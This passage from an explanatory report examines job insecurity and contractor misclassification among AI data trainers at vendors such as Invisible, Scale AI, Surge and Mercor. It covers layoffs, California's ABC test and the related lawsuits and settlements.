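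Matelich also told the remaining staff that they were there because "we have faith and trust in your ability to operate with excellence". Managers have an obvious reason to reassure the people they want to keep after a layoff. The scores are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the 31 were the weakest performers.

Invisible offered many of the 31 workers a move to a different OpenAI team. It is not known how many accepted, so the number who lost all their work at Invisible may be well below 31. The offers suggest that Invisible thought these workers could still do useful work for OpenAI.

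### How insecure the jobs were

Job insecurity here means that a client's decision can end a person's work, with no right to notice, severance pay or minimum hours. Only part of this is documented for Invisible's trainers.

| Source of insecurity | Evidence at Invisible |
|---|---|
| Dependence on the client's decisions | Strong: Palizban attributed the cuts to OpenAI's changing needs |
| No notice | Unknown: Business Insider did not report how much warning the 31 had |
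| No severance pay | Unknown: neither the trainers' contracts nor any payments are public |
| No guaranteed hours | Partial: one advertisement made hours depend on the volume of work |

The last row refers to the $5-an-hour job that Invisible Technologies advertised at 20 to 40 hours a week. A trainer's hours could drop from 40 to 20, halving their pay, without the trainer losing the job. The same advertisement promised "unlimited vacation days", which are worth much less to an hourly worker unless the company pays for them.

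In its *Advanced AI Data Trainer* advertisement, Invisible Technologies made the job sound more secure. It told applicants that "the work is steady", but did not say whether it would still pay them for the required 40 hours a week if the client sent fewer tasks.

The March layoffs show that the work was not steady for everyone, although most trainers kept their jobs. The promise of steady work may still have been honest, since the advertisement is undated and Invisible may have written it while the project was expanding. But Invisible could not guarantee steady work, because its client decided how many trainers it wanted.

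A more recent Invisible Technologies advertisement, *AI Generalist (No Experience Required) (US Only)*, online in November 2026, is clearer about this. It offers beginners $20 an hour to rate and correct models' answers on a "project-by-project basis". It says they will be independent contractors without health insurance or paid time off, and must supply their own computer and internet connection.

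### The case for project work

Some of this work is temporary because OpenAI's researchers use outside trainers for experiments, and the tasks run out when an experiment ends. If OpenAI had needed to offer every trainer a permanent job, it would probably have hired fewer people and been less willing to hire beginners.

Many workers also like the flexibility. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which are very critical of the industry, acknowledge in their report that data workers value flexible and accessible work. A student or a freelance journalist may want a few hours of paid work between other commitments, and may not mind much when a project ends. A spokesperson for Scale AI told Gazetteer SF that feedback from its workers was "overwhelmingly positive", but Scale was defending itself against several lawsuits by its workers at the time, so its account is not neutral.

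Workers want flexibility in when they work, while clients want flexibility in how many people they pay. Invisible's 40-hour job, ideally done during US working hours, gave trainers little control over their schedules, and they could still lose work when a client needed fewer people. A vendor could also keep its projects short but give workers a few weeks' notice, or a payment when a project ends early.

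### What contractor status means in the United States

Federal law entitles most employees to a minimum wage and to one and a half times their usual pay for hours beyond 40 a week. California also requires employers to provide meal and rest breaks and reimburse business expenses. Independent contractors have none of these rights and generally cannot claim unemployment insurance when their work ends.

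Employee status would not necessarily have saved the 31 jobs or given the workers notice, because most US employers can dismiss employees without warning or severance pay. It would have made more difference to their wages while they worked and to their income afterwards.

A company cannot avoid these duties just by calling its workers contractors. Misclassification means treating someone as an independent contractor when the law counts them as an employee, and it can be expensive. Outside the AI industry, the US Department of Labor (2023) sued Arise Virtual Solutions for back wages on behalf of more than 22,000 people it considered misclassified.

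California uses a strict standard called the ABC test. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove all three of these conditions:

- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

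Suppose a software company pays a plumber to repair a sink. The plumber decides how to do the repair, plumbing is not part of the software business, and the plumber has other customers, so the company can probably prove all three conditions. A company that sells training data would have a harder time proving them for someone who writes that data full-time under its instructions. Condition B alone could decide the case, because the worker makes the product the company sells.

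A misclassification case can force a company to change how it hires. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Chiu secures $1 million settlement for workers misclassified by WorkWhile*, the gig-work company WorkWhile must treat its current and future California workers, except drivers, as employees and pay thousands of workers a total of $1 million.

### The lawsuits against AI vendors

Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco on 10 December 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reported that he accused the company of misclassifying and underpaying its workers, and of giving them too little time to write safe responses to questions about subjects such as self-harm.

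McKinney's complaint is largely about Scale's control over its workers. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, he alleged that Scale advertised $25 to $40 an hour but reduced or refused payment when a project ran over its time limit. Workers allegedly had no say over their tasks, rates or deadlines, had to use the company's chosen software, and were not paid for mandatory training. Scale disputed these claims, which would make condition A hard for it to prove if they were true.

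King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that Scale agreed to settle the case for $12.5 million without admitting liability, and that the San Francisco court gave the deal preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026.

The $12.5 million figure warrants some caution because it comes from a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers and uses the post to invite new clients, and no court document or major news outlet has confirmed it. The post also calls the settlement "seven-figure", but $12.5 million has eight figures. The post gives a case number, so anyone with access to the court's records can check the claim. It is unclear whether the court has given final approval.

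Even if the figure is right, it would average only $625 to $1,250 per worker before legal fees, based on the complaint's estimate that 10,000 to 20,000 Californians were affected. New England Biz Law Update had put the potential damages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A settlement also leaves open whether Scale's workers were employees, because no court has ruled on that question.

The US Department of Labor investigated Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and the freelance marketplace Upwork for possible wage law violations from at least August 2024, but later dropped the case. Gazetteer SF linked the decision to looser enforcement on contract work under the Trump administration.

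Workers have brought similar claims against other vendors that serve OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) covered a proposed class action of 20 May 2025, which accused Surge of gaining a "major windfall in labor costs" by misclassifying its annotators. Clarkson Law Firm brought both the Scale and Surge cases, according to its *AI Taskers and Trainers*. No ruling or settlement in the Surge case appears to be public.

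A worker sued a third vendor, Mercor, for misclassification in federal court in Texas in May 2026. By June, the company was asking the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026). In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the court, and workers often have to bring their claims one by one. If Mercor succeeds, the case may never produce a public ruling on whether its trainers are employees.

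There is no known misclassification suit against Invisible. The cases against its competitors concern those companies' contracts and practices, so they are not evidence that Invisible broke the law. California's rules would also do little to help the many trainers who worked outside the United States.

### Larger cuts in 2025

Invisible's layoffs were small compared with later ones. On 12 September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 people who trained its chatbot Grok. They were mostly generalists, and xAI said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance.

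The terms of xAI's layoffs are better known than those of Invisible's. Business Recorder's *Musk’s xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025) reports that the workers lost access to the company's systems the same day, but that xAI would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, which was 11 weeks away. They had no warning that the work would stop, but they had some time to look for another job before the pay stopped.

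These workers also seem to have had a different legal status from Invisible's trainers. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes an email telling them that "your employment with xAI will conclude", which suggests that they were xAI's own staff. The company still laid them off when it decided it wanted different skills.

Mercor's case is closer to Invisible's because the client hired the workers through a vendor. On 11 November 2025, Mercor told contractors that Musen, a project for Meta, was ending because of "project scope changes". Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported that more than 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak, and that several said they had recently heard it would last until the end of the year.

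Mercor then offered contractors work on a project called Nova for $16 an hour, compared with $21 on Musen. One person who took the offer said the tasks were the same, and that contractors had talked about a boycott but were "not in a financial place to do so".

Mercor's email presented the lower rate as a trade for steadier work, with more tasks available and higher limits on weekly hours. This may have had some merit, since Musen had often stopped and restarted, and contractors told Forbes that Mercor had cut back promised hours in the project's last weeks. But a worker would need 31% more hours on Nova to earn the same amount, so someone who had 40 hours a week on Musen would need 52.5. Wilkins, in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, described the offer as a chance to work more for less pay, which is accurate for anyone who had regular hours on Musen.

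Mercor called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" but would not say what was wrong with it. It also said it tells contractors throughout a project that the work is temporary. That is a fair answer to anyone who expected a permanent job, but it doesn't answer contractors who had heard that this project would run for several more weeks.

A typical Mercor contractor seems to get little work, judging by the company's own figures. In October 2025 Mercor said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had put the average rate at $95 an hour, so $50 would pay for about half an hour of work a day. Some contractors surely worked full days, so many others must have had little or nothing to do. This calculation is rough because the figures are rounded and may not cover the same period.

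Contractors on OpenAI's projects can still lose their work suddenly, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the client's budget. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reported in September that several people hired to review ChatGPT prompts and help train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI tools. The agencies involved managed more than 10,000 contractors and were checking their work for AI use.
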